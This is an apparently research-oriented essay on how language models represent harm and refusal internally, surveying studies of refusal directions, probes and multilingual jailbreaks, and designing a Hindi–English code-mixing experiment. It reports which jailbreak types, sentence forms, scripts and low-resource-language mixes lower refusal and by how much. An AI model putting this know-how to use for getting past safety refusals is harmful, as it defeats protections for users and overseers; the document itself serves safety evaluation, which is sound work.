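A model's hidden state for each token is a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers can average these numbers over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is called a direction. It assigns a weight to each number, and those weights turn any new hidden state into a single score:

signal = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

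Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the hidden state and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. Two directions with different weights can give very different scores for the same request.

Suppose a model's hidden state has only two numbers. The harm signal is their sum (both weights are 1). The refusal signal is the first number alone (the weights are 1 and 0), and the model refuses when the refusal signal exceeds 3.

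| Request | Hidden state | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, English | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | Answers |
| Harmful, English | (4, 3) | 7 | 4 | Refuses |
| Harmful, mixed, harm registered | (2, 4) | 6 | 2 | Answers |
| Harmful, mixed, harm missed | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | Answers |

In the third row, the harm signal is almost as strong as in English, but too little of it contributes to the number that triggers refusal. In the fourth row, the model fails to detect the harm at all.

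Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced the idea of a refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) and found one in each of 13 open chat models. When they strengthened the signal along this direction, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they suppressed the signal, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, which shows that it helps to cause refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later reported different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of unclear requests. Strengthening any of them had much the same effect on behaviour, so a single direction remains a useful simplification.

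Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests, which the models nearly always refused, with harmless ones, which they nearly always answered, so the direction they found could have represented either harm or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by examining harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's message, hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful. Chat systems add a few fixed tokens after the message, and at the last of these, hidden states grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. When a model answered a harmful request, its hidden state therefore resembled those of other harmful requests at the first position and those of other answered requests at the second.

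Zhao and colleagues also added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harm signal tended to change the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal usually left it at "No". They took this as evidence that refusal can increase without any change in the model's assessment of harm.

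That second result is less convincing. In the comments on the researchers' online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that replying "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by making typical refusal words more likely. If "No" is one of those words, the reply would stay the same even if the assessment of harm had changed. The result for the harm signal doesn't have this problem, because "Certainly" is not a refusal word.

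Both kinds of failure in the toy example occur in practice. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the two signals during three types of successful jailbreak. Role-play prompts lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high, while requests disguised as computer code lowered both. Rewording the request lowered the harm signal but not the refusal signal. The models still answered the reworded requests, so a single refusal threshold can't be the whole explanation.

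The harm signal often returned once the model began writing its answer, too late to prevent the answer. Chua and colleagues then trained two models so that harmful content would raise both signals together, during the prompt and during the answer. After this training, the average attack success rate fell to less than a quarter of its previous level. They did not test code-mixed prompts, so their results don't show which failure mixing causes.

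### One refusal signal across languages

The languages that models handle well seem to share a refusal signal, rather than each having its own that a mixed prompt might fail to trigger. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages and found that a refusal direction calculated in one language usually controlled refusals in the others. When they strengthened the English signal in Gemma 2, the model stopped complying with harmful requests in most languages. The main exception was Yoruba, where compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

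A shared refusal signal would not explain why models refuse less in some languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that hidden states for harmful and harmless requests are less distinct outside English, so harmful requests trigger the signal more weakly. They measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when hidden states for the same kind of request lie close together and far from those for the other kind. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

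| Language | Complied with harmful requests | Separation of harmful and harmless |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

English has the clearest separation and the lowest compliance, as the explanation predicts, but the other four languages don't fit. German has the poorest separation but was nearly as safe as English. Yoruba has better separation than German, Thai or Chinese but was by far the least safe. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's silhouette score to harmful requests lying unusually close to one another, which suggests that the score is a poor measure of what refusal depends on.

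Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in their set. Ivanova's *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (October 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Complied | Complied with English refusal signal strengthened | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | not reported | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.17 |
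| Yoruba | 61.5% | not reported | 0.09 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.07 |

Here poorer separation does go with higher compliance, except for a small reversal between Bashkir and Tajik. The refusal direction calculated from English worked almost perfectly in Belarusian and roughly halved compliance in the other two languages. Ivanova concludes that refusal directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik do not reliably affect refusals in any language. The published figures are less clear-cut, since suppressing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%.

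A model that already refuses well in both languages probably doesn't need a separate refusal signal for mixed prompts. It is more likely to fail because the harmful content triggers the shared signal too weakly. However, neither study used mixed prompts or included Hindi.

### What Minionese measured on mixed prompts

*Minionese*, published in July 2026, comes closer to answering this for code-mixing. Ifebi and colleagues took 385 harmful requests, wrote a harmless counterpart to each with the same structure and length, and altered both in four ways, including full translation and code-mixing. They covered 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by amount of training text, and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

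The code-mixed version translates only the words that differ between the harmful request and its harmless twin. In one harmless example, the Japanese words for "encouraging peace and support toward" come between *Write a letter* and *a specific group or individual*. English supplies the command and the overall grammar. The Japanese words follow English order, but Japanese puts the verb after its object, so the inserted part isn't an embedded-language island and a bilingual person would be unlikely to write the sentence this way.

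With full translation, Llama's attack success rate averaged about 8% in the top tier and over 70% in the bottom two, though the rate for Hindi, in the third tier, was only 15%. With code-mixing, the rate rose less between tiers but was still high in the lowest.

| Language | Llama, full translation | Llama, mixed | Aya, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 100% | 82% | 62% |
| Zulu | 97% | 85% | 62% |
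| Guaraní | not stated | 46% | 42% |

This gives some support to Prediction 1, that refusal follows the language of the harmful words, because refusals collapsed even though the grammar and the command stayed in English. But the scoring counted any response that was not a refusal as a success, so confused answers could have inflated the success rates. Ifebi and colleagues filtered out incoherent responses, but their filter checked only a response's language, length and characters, not whether it addressed the request. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* also observes that there was no reversed version for comparison.

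Ifebi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers (probes) to tell harmful requests from their harmless twins using only the models' hidden states. In the top three tiers, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Those tiers include Swahili, where Qwen and Aya complied with about 95% of fully translated harmful requests. These cases resemble the third row of the toy example, in which the model registers harm but the refusal signal stays below the threshold. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes did little better than chance in the later layers, which is closer to the fourth row.

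They then compared the probes' weights across languages. The angle between the English weights and those for other top-tier languages was 40 to 65 degrees. In the lowest tier it approached 90 degrees, the angle at which two directions have nothing in common. On their account, harm in a low-resource language registers in a part of the hidden state that barely affects refusal. The angles may exaggerate the difference, because each language had its own probe, with several thousand weights fitted to a few hundred pairs, and two equally accurate probes trained this way can have quite different weights.

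All of these measurements come from fully translated prompts. Ifebi and colleagues propose that code-mixing disrupts how a model identifies the language it is reading, but no published measurement of hidden states on mixed prompts supports this. They infer it from mixing being effective in every tier, and describe it as a hypothesis for later experiments to check. A simpler explanation for the smaller rise between tiers is that most of a mixed prompt stays in English.

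### What a probe detects

A probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones without detecting harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on requests from the same collections as their training data. When they replaced the harmful content of those requests with something innocent but kept the surrounding wording, the probes labelled most of the innocent versions harmful, and accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. Rewording the innocent requests restored most of the accuracy, so the probes had evidently learned how harmful requests are usually phrased. The probes also labelled as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

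Each harmless twin in *Minionese* has the same structure as its harmful counterpart, which largely rules out phrasing as an explanation, but not vocabulary. A probe that detected the Swahili words for violence would score well even if the model had not identified what the user wanted. The model might then comply because it had not fully recognised the harm, rather than because a finished assessment failed to reach the refusal signal.

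### Refusal and the form of a command

Part of the refusal signal seems to come from grammar. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones that sound harmful, all phrased as commands. They rewrote each in seven other forms, including statements and several kinds of question. They tried every prompt ten times on 16 models and counted an attack as successful if any attempt produced a harmful answer. Every model was less safe when the request wasn't a command. The success rate for the least safe form was higher than for commands by 15 percentage points in the most robust model and 71 in the least robust.

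Klerings and colleagues checked whether the models still registered harm by training probes on commands and testing them on all eight forms. Probe accuracy stayed at around 70% across the forms, while attack success varied widely. They conclude that harm recognition is intact whatever the form. "Unchanged" would be safer than "intact", since the probes were wrong about 30% of the time and guessing would be wrong half the time, although the benign requests were chosen to be difficult.

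The researchers then looked for the cause in a small version of Gemma 2. One internal feature, automatically labelled as responding to imperative verbs, was more active on commands than on other forms. The model had answered 97 harmful requests that weren't phrased as commands. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model refused all 97. Strengthening randomly chosen features produced refusals in only about 18% of cases, so disturbing the model doesn't fully explain the effect. Weakening the feature on harmful commands had a much smaller effect, stopping the refusal in 23% of cases and leading to a harmful answer in 8%.

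A command alone is not enough to trigger refusal, however. Three of the larger models refused almost none of a set of harmless everyday commands. Klerings and colleagues therefore compare the mechanism to a soft logical "and", in which refusal usually needs both harm and a command. In the toy example, suppose harmful content and a command each add 2 to the refusal signal, and the model refuses when the total passes 3. A harmful command scores 4, so the model refuses it. A harmful question or a harmless command scores 2, so the model answers it.

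Models probably learn this pattern from their training data. In three open collections used to train chat models, commands made up 59% to 87% of the English prompts, depending on the collection and the stage of training. To test the link, Klerings and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B three times, starting from its pretrained state each time. They varied only the safety examples, which were about 1% of the data.

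| Form of the harmful request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Four kinds of question | 69–86% | 38–58% | 10–13% |
| Least safe form | 90% | 85% | 8% |

Klerings and colleagues report in their summary that varied safety examples cut the worst-case attack success rate from 85% to 8%, but the 8% applies only to the form of attack that had been the worst. The success rate of attacks phrased as commands rose from 0% to 23%, so the new worst case is 23%. They suggest this happened because the varied set contained fewer safety examples phrased as commands, and because nearly all the ordinary training examples still taught the model to obey commands. Scores on general ability hardly changed. The overall improvement is large, and it suggests that the form of the safety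 examples matters as well as their number.

### Whether the matrix language could weaken the command cue

All of this evidence is from English, and Klerings and colleagues say they don't know whether the results hold in other languages. Still, it suggests a way the matrix language could affect refusal. The argument has three premises.

1. Refusal depends partly on an internal signal that the user has given a command.
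2. In a mixed clause, the matrix language marks the command.
3. The signal responds more strongly to an English command than to one in the other language.

The first premise rests on the English experiments. The second follows from what a matrix language does. In the Hindi-framed window request, the ending of *batao* marks the command, while the English-framed one marks it by putting *tell* first, with no subject. The third premise is a guess, but a plausible one if most of the commands in a model's safety training were in English.

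If all three premises hold, changing the matrix language from English to Hindi would weaken the command signal, and the model would refuse less often even if it registered the harm equally well in both. This would explain Prediction 2, that refusal follows the matrix language, even if grammar doesn't affect harm recognition. No one appears to have tested this explanation, and no published experiment has measured the command signal on a mixed prompt.

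The best reason to doubt the third premise is that models seem to share much of their grammatical knowledge between languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, 2025) studied Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B in 23 languages, including Hindi. They looked for the internal features that carry information about number, gender and tense, and found that up to half of the most important features for a concept were the same across languages. When they removed the shared features from Llama, the accuracy of classifiers that detect these concepts fell to 61% on average. Llama had learned these features even though more than 90% of its training text was English. If it represents commands in the same way, *batao* and *tell* would activate the same signal, and changing the matrix language would not affect that signal.

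That objection is strong but not decisive. The main examples from Brinkmann and colleagues are number, gender and tense, so commands could differ. Even in the best case, half of the most important features were not shared. A shared feature might also respond more weakly to Hindi than to English, and even a slightly weaker response could matter for a request near the refusal threshold.

The safety experiments suggest that any effect is small, at least for well-resourced languages. In the component-translation study, translating the instruction from English into Spanish or Chinese barely lowered refusals in Gemini and DeepSeek. Only Mistral's larger drop with Chinese instructions fits the hypothesis well in that study. *Minionese* also shows that an English command is not enough to protect a model, because its mixed prompts usually kept the English command and still drew many unsafe answers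 in Yoruba and Zulu. The hypothesis could still hold, since a command would add little if the model had failed to register the harm.

Unlike the other explanations, the hypothesis predicts that changing the matrix language will reduce refusals more for requests phrased as commands than for those phrased as questions, because questions have no command marking to lose.

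## Designing a test that separates grammar from content words

To separate grammar from content words, an experiment has to vary them independently, which takes four versions of every request. The window sentences used so far are poor test material because one changes language six times and the other three, and they contain different amounts of English. A slightly longer request avoids both problems almost entirely.

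| Grammar | Content words | Request |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | *Tell me an easy method for the daily cleaning of this round red window.* |
| English | Hindi | *Tell me an aasaan tareeka for the rozana safai of this gol lal khidki.* |
| Hindi | English | *Mujhe is round red window ki daily cleaning ke liye ek easy method batao.* |
| Hindi | Hindi | *Mujhe is gol lal khidki ki rozana safai ke liye ek aasaan tareeka batao.* |

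Every version has 14 words. Seven are the nouns and adjectives that specify what the user wants, and the other seven supply the grammar or ask for the answer. Both mixes are therefore half English and half Hindi, and score 50 on the Code-Mixing Index. If a model refused one mix more often than the other, the number of English words could not be the reason.

The wording is a little stiff because the action has to be a noun. English has no ordinary way to use a Hindi verb, but *safai* ("cleaning") fits either grammar. The Hindi adjectives also never change their endings, whereas *badi* ("big") would have carried a Hindi feminine ending into the English sentence. Myers-Scotton counts *tell* and *me* as content morphemes, but in this design they count as grammar because the verb marks the sentence as a command.

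Some differences remain. Hindi reverses the order of the three main phrases, so the window comes first and the method last. The command verb begins the English sentence but ends the Hindi one, which adds one switch to the Hindi-framed mix, so it has six switches and the other mix has five. Both mixes also end in a Hindi word, and when *OLA* tested models, the last word affected the language they replied in. Ending all four versions with the same word, such as *thanks*, would remove that problem but add an English word to each.

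Naturalness is the hardest property to equalise. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, a Hindi speaker rated the naturalness of romanised questions at an average of 4.54 out of 5 when the grammar was Hindi and 3.89 when it was English. Only one person gave these ratings, but linguists would expect the same result because bilingual speakers insert English nouns into Hindi far more often than Hindi nouns into English.

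### Harmless twins

Each harmful request needs a harmless twin in the same four versions, for a total of eight prompts. The twin is the same sentence with only the words that make it harmful replaced. Ifebi and colleagues made their pairs this way, using GPT-5.4 to propose harmless substitutes for the harmful phrases in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and human reviewers to check the results.

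*JailbreakBench* (2024) matches its pairs by topic instead. Its 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests cover the same subjects, but the wording within a pair can differ a good deal. For example, it pairs a request for a plan to commit fraud with a request for a description of known cases.

Every request in the experiment needs a harmless twin with the same structure, to test whether the model refuses sentences because they look strange. Some requests could also have a harmless twin on the same topic, to test whether the model refuses anything that mentions a dangerous subject.

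Researchers can take the harmful requests from these collections without printing any of them. They would have to reword many to fit the sentence pattern, and some won't fit. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* kept 190 of its 300 sampled requests after its checks. At that rate, a team would need about 316 requests to end up with 200, and more if human checkers were stricter than the software. With each request in four versions, 200 pairs make 1,600 prompts for each language pair.

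### Language pairs and script

Hindi and English differ in word order, so it is easy to tell which one supplies the grammar. But swapping the grammar then changes the word order and the function words together. A second language pair with similar word order would help to separate them. With Spanish, the two mixes would be:

- *Dime un easy method para la daily cleaning de esta round red window.*
- *Tell me a método fácil for the limpieza diaria of this ventana roja redonda.*

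Both sentences in the Spanish pair mention the method, the cleaning and the window in the same order. If the language of the grammar affected refusals with Hindi but not with Spanish, word order would be a likely cause, although the model might also know Spanish better. However, *ventana roja redonda* keeps Spanish adjective order and gender endings inside the English sentence. Using single nouns would avoid this.

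The script has to stay the same in all four versions. Ifebi and colleagues found that Llama's attack success rate on fully translated Hindi requests was 15% in Devanagari and 99% in Latin letters. Some of that increase may be confusion, but an 84-point difference would hide any effect of grammar.

Latin letters are the better choice for the main test, because the Hindi annotators in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* say people mostly write Hinglish that way in casual messages. Each Hindi word, such as *khidki*, should have one fixed spelling throughout. Researchers could then repeat the test with the Hindi words in Devanagari and analyse those results separately.

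### Natural and artificial mixes

Kodali, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *From Human Judgements to Predictive Models*, give three ways to mix the sentence "I conduct research on code-mixing".

| Mixed sentence | Grammar | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| *Main code-mixing par research karta hoon.* | Hindi | Acceptable |
| *I do shodhkarya on code-mixing.* | English | Grammatical but unnatural |
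| *Main conduct research code-mixing par.* | Neither throughout | Unacceptable |

Researchers can easily leave out sentences like the last one, but they need the kind in the middle row because English grammar with Hindi nouns is one of the experiment's four conditions. The best they can do is choose requests that speakers find tolerable in that form, and then check whether the results depend on how natural the sentences sound.

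Annotators' comments in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* give some guidance on writing acceptable mixed sentences. The Spanish annotator found that naturalness depended on whether one language supplied the structure of the whole clause, not on how much mixing there was. Questions that began *Contra quién did* ("Against whom did") scored badly, while English questions with a single Spanish noun scored well. In Bengali, which puts the verb last as Hindi does, long sentences with several clauses tended to sound wrong, so short requests of one clause are the least likely to sound wrong in a test.

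Two of the five predictions need extra versions of the test requests. Prediction 3 compares natural mixes with artificial ones, so some technical requests with Hindi grammar should appear in two versions, like the earlier printer sentences. One uses the usual English technical terms, and the other uses Hindi for those terms and English for ordinary words. Prediction 5 concerns ungrammatical switches, which researchers can create by replacing one Hindi function word with its English equivalent, such as *ki* with *of*.

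### Which content words to switch

The main test should switch all seven content words, because switching only some would leave content words in both languages and make the comparison less clear. A smaller follow-up could switch only the words that make the request harmful. Researchers can identify these without a toxicity score, since they are the words that differ between a harmful request and its twin.

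Nouns and adjectives are easier to switch than verbs. The Japanese annotators also found sentences with switched nouns more natural than those with switched verbs. Turning the action into a noun, as with *safai*, keeps it among the words that change language. If the action stayed in the verb, its language would change with the grammar, and the design would fail for any request in which the action is the harmful part.

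Each item also needs an everyday word in both languages. *Computer* has no common Hindi equivalent, so it belongs in the extra versions for Prediction 3, not the main set. Loanwords cause trouble in English sentences too. The Korean annotators disliked seeing Korean words borrowed from English there, such as the Korean spelling of *series*, and a Hindi speaker might similarly wonder why someone had written *filmein*.

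### Matching the amount translated

Mixes with equal word counts can still contain different amounts of text. Hindi words may be longer, and a model may split *khidki* into several tokens but keep *window* whole. Researchers should count words, characters and tokens for each model, and choose requests for which the two mixes are close on all three. This matters because, in a pilot for the component-translation study, a 13-point gap in unsafe answers appeared only among requests with unequal numbers of translated parts.

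The number of content words should also equal the number of function words, as in the window request, or one mix will contain more English than the other. In *Tell me a method for the cleaning of this window*, only three of the ten words are nouns. Translating those nouns into Hindi leaves the sentence 70% English, while a version with Hindi grammar and the same nouns in English would be mostly Hindi. If the model then refused the version with English grammar more often, the cause could equally be the grammar or the amount of English.

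### Checks by bilingual speakers

Bilingual speakers should check that each version keeps the meaning, has the intended grammar and sounds reasonably natural. Mixing indices can't replace their judgement. Kodali and colleagues collected ratings for 16,642 Hindi–English sentences. The strongest correlation between an index and the ratings was −0.2, for the number of switches in computer-generated sentences. For sentences from Twitter, the correlations were close to zero.

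Kodali and colleagues' procedure would suit this experiment. They asked three students who had grown up speaking Hindi to rate each sentence from 1 to 5 and to ignore the spelling of romanised words. They then added up the differences between each pair of ratings, so ratings of 2, 3 and 4 give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. They discarded sentences with a total above 4, which left 87% of them. The raters came from different parts of India, which matters because people in different places mix languages differently.

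A safety experiment could also require, for instance, that both mixes average at least 3 and that their averages differ by no more than 1. The raters could judge naturalness on the harmless twins, which have the same structure, so that they read less harmful text. A smaller group would still have to check the meaning of the harmful versions.

Those checkers should look for more than literal accuracy. Government AI safety institutes from several countries tested two models in ten languages. Their report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), concludes that literal translation is not enough and warns that English names left in translated prompts can accidentally make those prompts code-mixed. The simplest remedy is to use requests without names.

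### Testing comprehension separately

Researchers should test comprehension in a new conversation, so that the test can't affect whether the model refuses. They could ask the model to restate each request in English, and have a bilingual speaker or a judge model check the result. Some models may refuse to restate a harmful request, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model understood it. Researchers should therefore also check whether the model answers the harmless twin sensibly and whether it can translate each Hindi content word on its own.

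The last check helps explain why a model misreads the sentence. If the model can translate *khidki* and *safai* separately, it has trouble with the mixture. Otherwise, it probably lacks the vocabulary.

The main result should still include every request. Analysing only the requests that the model understands in both versions is a useful check, but those requests may be unusually simple.

### Choosing models and judges

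If a model refuses every prompt, its refusal rate can't differ between conditions. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores in English and across all four languages tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash would be more informative, because it scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across the four languages, or about 0.49 across the three other than English. A pilot should confirm that each model refuses less often in Hindi than in English, since Predictions 1 and 2 assume this.

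Every prompt should include the same instruction to reply in English. Otherwise the language of the answer could vary with the language of the grammar and affect safety by itself, as it did for GPT-3.5 in the experiment by Song and colleagues. A smaller run without it would show whether the instruction changes the result.

English replies are also easier for a language model to judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used language models as judges and found that researchers tended to trust the judges too much and often relied on only one. Two judges from different companies would be better, with people checking a sample from each of the four versions.

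Studies usually report agreement between a judge and people as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is agreement no better than chance. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports 91% agreement on whether answers were unsafe but only 79% on whether a model had refused a benign request. With chance agreement at 50%, these give kappas of 0.82 and 0.58. The sample was deliberately weighted toward difficult cases, but the gap suggests that a judge needs to be checked separately on the harmless twins.

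Agreement also varies between languages. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, report a kappa of 0.91 for Hindi and 0.56 for Telugu, where four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. The Hindi figure is probably too high, because the native speaker could see the judge's label before deciding. *IndicSafe* (2026), which had 18 bilingual annotators label 3,000 responses, found average agreement of about 0.64. For refusals, Zhou and colleagues found agreement of 0.95 on responses to English prompts and 0.85 on responses to mixed ones, though the mixed sample had only 55.

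An error that is equally common in all four versions has little effect on the contrast, but an uneven one can distort it. Suppose a model actually refuses 93% of requests with Hindi grammar and English content words, and 86% of those with English grammar and Hindi content words. If the judge missed one in twenty refusals in the second version and none in the first, the measured rates would be 93% and about 82%, so the contrast would appear to be about 11 points instead of 7.

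Models also refuse differently in different languages. Vij and colleagues found that models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where such refusals would seem rude. In some other languages, including Telugu and Malay, the models gave a warning and then partly harmful instructions. The judge should therefore record separately whether a response refuses and whether it contains unsafe content.

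### Empty and confused answers

Researchers have handled confused answers in several ways. Garg and colleagues gave them a separate label, "unusable", and Vij and colleagues added a "not applicable" category for responses that fitted no other. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) counts both invalid and unsafe responses as failures, which would make a badly confused model look unsafe. Its annotators also agreed less often about invalid responses (90.2%) than about safe or unsafe ones (about 96%), so no rule will sort them perfectly.

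A confused answer should count as neither a refusal nor an unsafe answer. Researchers should retry an empty answer once and then treat it as missing, because it may come from the company's filter or a technical fault. In the component-translation study, counting ten empty answers as non-refusals would have inflated the main contrasts by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Researchers should write these rules down before seeing any results and report whether the conclusion changes when confused answers are left out.

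### Calculating the effects

Suppose the experiment produced these refusal rates for harmful requests. The numbers are invented.

| | English content words | Hindi content words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English grammar | 96% | 86% | −10 |
| Hindi grammar | 93% | 84% | −9 |
| Change | −3 | −2 | |

The grammar effect is the average change in refusals when the grammar switches from English to Hindi and the content words stay the same. The content effect is the average change when only the content words switch.

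grammar effect = ½ × [(93 − 96) + (84 − 86)] = −2.5

content effect = ½ × [(86 − 96) + (84 − 93)] = −9.5

interaction = (84 − 93) − (86 − 96) = +1

reversal contrast = 93 − 86 = +7

In this example, Hindi content words lower refusals almost four times as much as Hindi grammar does. The interaction, which shows whether the effect of one depends on the other, is small. Changing both lowers refusals by 12 points, compared with 13 if the separate drops of 3 and 10 added up.

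The reversal contrast always equals the grammar effect minus the content effect, in this case −2.5 − (−9.5) = 7. A study that tested only the two mixes would therefore find +7 if Hindi grammar had no effect and Hindi content words lowered refusals by 7 points, but also if Hindi grammar lowered refusals by 10 points and Hindi content words lowered them by 17. The study would need the all-English and all-Hindi versions to tell these cases apart.

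The harmless twins show whether the effect depends on the request being harmful. If the model refused 2% of the twins in both mixes, their contrast would be zero, and the 7-point contrast would be specific to harmful requests. But if it refused 8% of the twins with Hindi grammar and 1% of those with English grammar, their contrast would also be 7 points. The model would then seem more inclined to refuse any mixed request with Hindi grammar, harmful or not.

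### Why paired counts matter

A contrast of 7 percentage points across 200 requests is a net difference of 14 requests, but its reliability depends on how many requests changed in each direction. The table compares two invented models with the same contrast.

| Outcome for the same request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in both mixes | 169 | 103 |
| Refused only with Hindi grammar and English content words | 17 | 37 |
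| Refused only with English grammar and Hindi content words | 3 | 23 |
| Refused in neither | 11 | 37 |
| Refusal rates in the two mixes | 93% and 86% | 70% and 63% |
| Exact p | 0.003 | 0.09 |

The exact McNemar test uses only the discordant pairs, the requests whose outcome changed, like the 12 and two behind Gemini's Spanish contrast. With n discordant pairs, of which b went in the more common direction, the probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance is:

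p = 2 × [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from n. For model A, n is 20 and b is 17:

p = 2 × (1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.003

For model B, a split of 37 to 23 gives a p-value of about 0.09, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. So many of its requests changed in each direction that a net difference of 14 could easily be due to chance. A test that ignored the pairing would give about 0.02 for model A and 0.14 for model B, because it would treat the two mixes as if they came from unrelated sets of requests.

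These counts also affect how many requests the experiment needs. If the true contrast is 7 points and 10% of requests are discordant, as with model A, a standard approximation gives about 160 requests for an 80% chance of detecting it. If 30% are discordant, as with model B, the number rises to about 480. Detecting a difference of only 2.5 points would take about 1,250 requests even with 10% discordant. Two hundred requests could reveal a moderate contrast but would probably miss a small effect of grammar.

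Confused answers can also change the result. Suppose that ten of the 17 requests that model A refused only with Hindi grammar had drawn confused answers in the other mix. Leaving them out would reduce the split to 7 against 3, with a p of 0.34, and the contrast to about 2 points. Most of the apparent loss of safety would then have come from the model misreading the requests.

The grammar and content effects are each calculated from all four versions of a request, so the McNemar test doesn't apply to them directly. Garg and colleagues faced a similar problem and used a regression that groups all responses to the same prompt. Another solution is to resample whole requests, keeping each request's four versions together.

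The team should also name its main test in advance. If it tests several models and language pairs, it should apply the Holm correction, although model A's result would remain significant if its p-value were the smallest of up to 19 tests. One response per prompt may be enough at the most predictable setting, where repetition changed none of the labels that Zhou and colleagues checked. At ordinary settings, the team should run each prompt several times.

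### What each pattern would mean

The next table sets out the results that would support each prediction and each rival explanation. "Contrast" means the reversal contrast.

| Explanation | Pattern in refusals | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction 1: refusal follows the content words | Large content effect, little grammar effect, positive contrast | The contrast remains in Devanagari, in Spanish and among requests that the model understands |
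| Prediction 2: refusal follows the matrix language | Large grammar effect, little content effect, negative contrast | The model answers the harmless twins equally well in both mixes |
| Prediction 3: familiar technical terms help | More refusals when Hindi-framed requests keep English technical terms | The model can translate the Hindi terms on their own |
| Prediction 4: the kind of harm matters | Larger content effect for technical requests than for abusive ones | Speakers judge the insults equally strong in both languages |
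| Prediction 5: models have learned where people switch | An ungrammatical switch changes refusals in either direction | Grammatical wording that is just as rare has no such effect |
| Misreading | The contrast disappears among requests that the model understands | Poor answers to the harmless twins in the less safe version |
| Spelling | Positive contrast in Latin letters, smaller in Devanagari | Little or no contrast in Spanish |
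| Scarce pretraining text | The content effect grows as the Hindi words become rarer | Poor answers to harmless twins with equally rare words |
| Scarce safety training, if only the amount of English matters | Grammar and content effects about equal, contrast near zero | Good answers to the harmless twins |
| Weaker command cue | Larger grammar effect for commands than for questions | The model registers harm equally well in both mixes |
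| Suspicion of unusual sentences | More refusals of the less natural mix | The same pattern in the harmless twins |

The invented results fit Prediction 1, but spelling or scarce pretraining could explain them equally well, because all three predict a positive contrast. The Devanagari and Spanish versions would help rule out spelling, and the twins and the translation of single words would help rule out scarce pretraining. If the contrast remained after these checks, Prediction 1 would be the best remaining explanation.

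Unlike the rival explanations, Prediction 1 also implies that alarming English words will make a model refuse some harmless requests. It should refuse fewer of them when the same words are in Hindi. Harmless requests on dangerous topics, like those in *JailbreakBench*, would test this better than the structural twins, which usually contain no alarming words.

Testing the command cue requires one more set of prompts, with the same requests phrased as questions, such as *What is an easy method for the daily cleaning of this round red window?* If Hindi grammar lowered refusals by 8 points for commands but only 1 point for questions, that would support the idea that Hindi grammar gives the model a weaker cue that a prompt is a command. If it lowered both by 8 points, some other feature of the grammar would have to be responsible.

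A contrast near zero would fit the idea that only the amount of English matters, provided the grammar and content effects were both clearly below zero. The contrast would also be near zero if all four versions had similar refusal rates, but that would mean the model was about as safe in Hindi as in English.

### What the test could not settle

Researchers would have to measure a model's hidden states on the same prompts to learn whether it detected the harm in a request it answered. They can do this only with models whose internal activity they can inspect.

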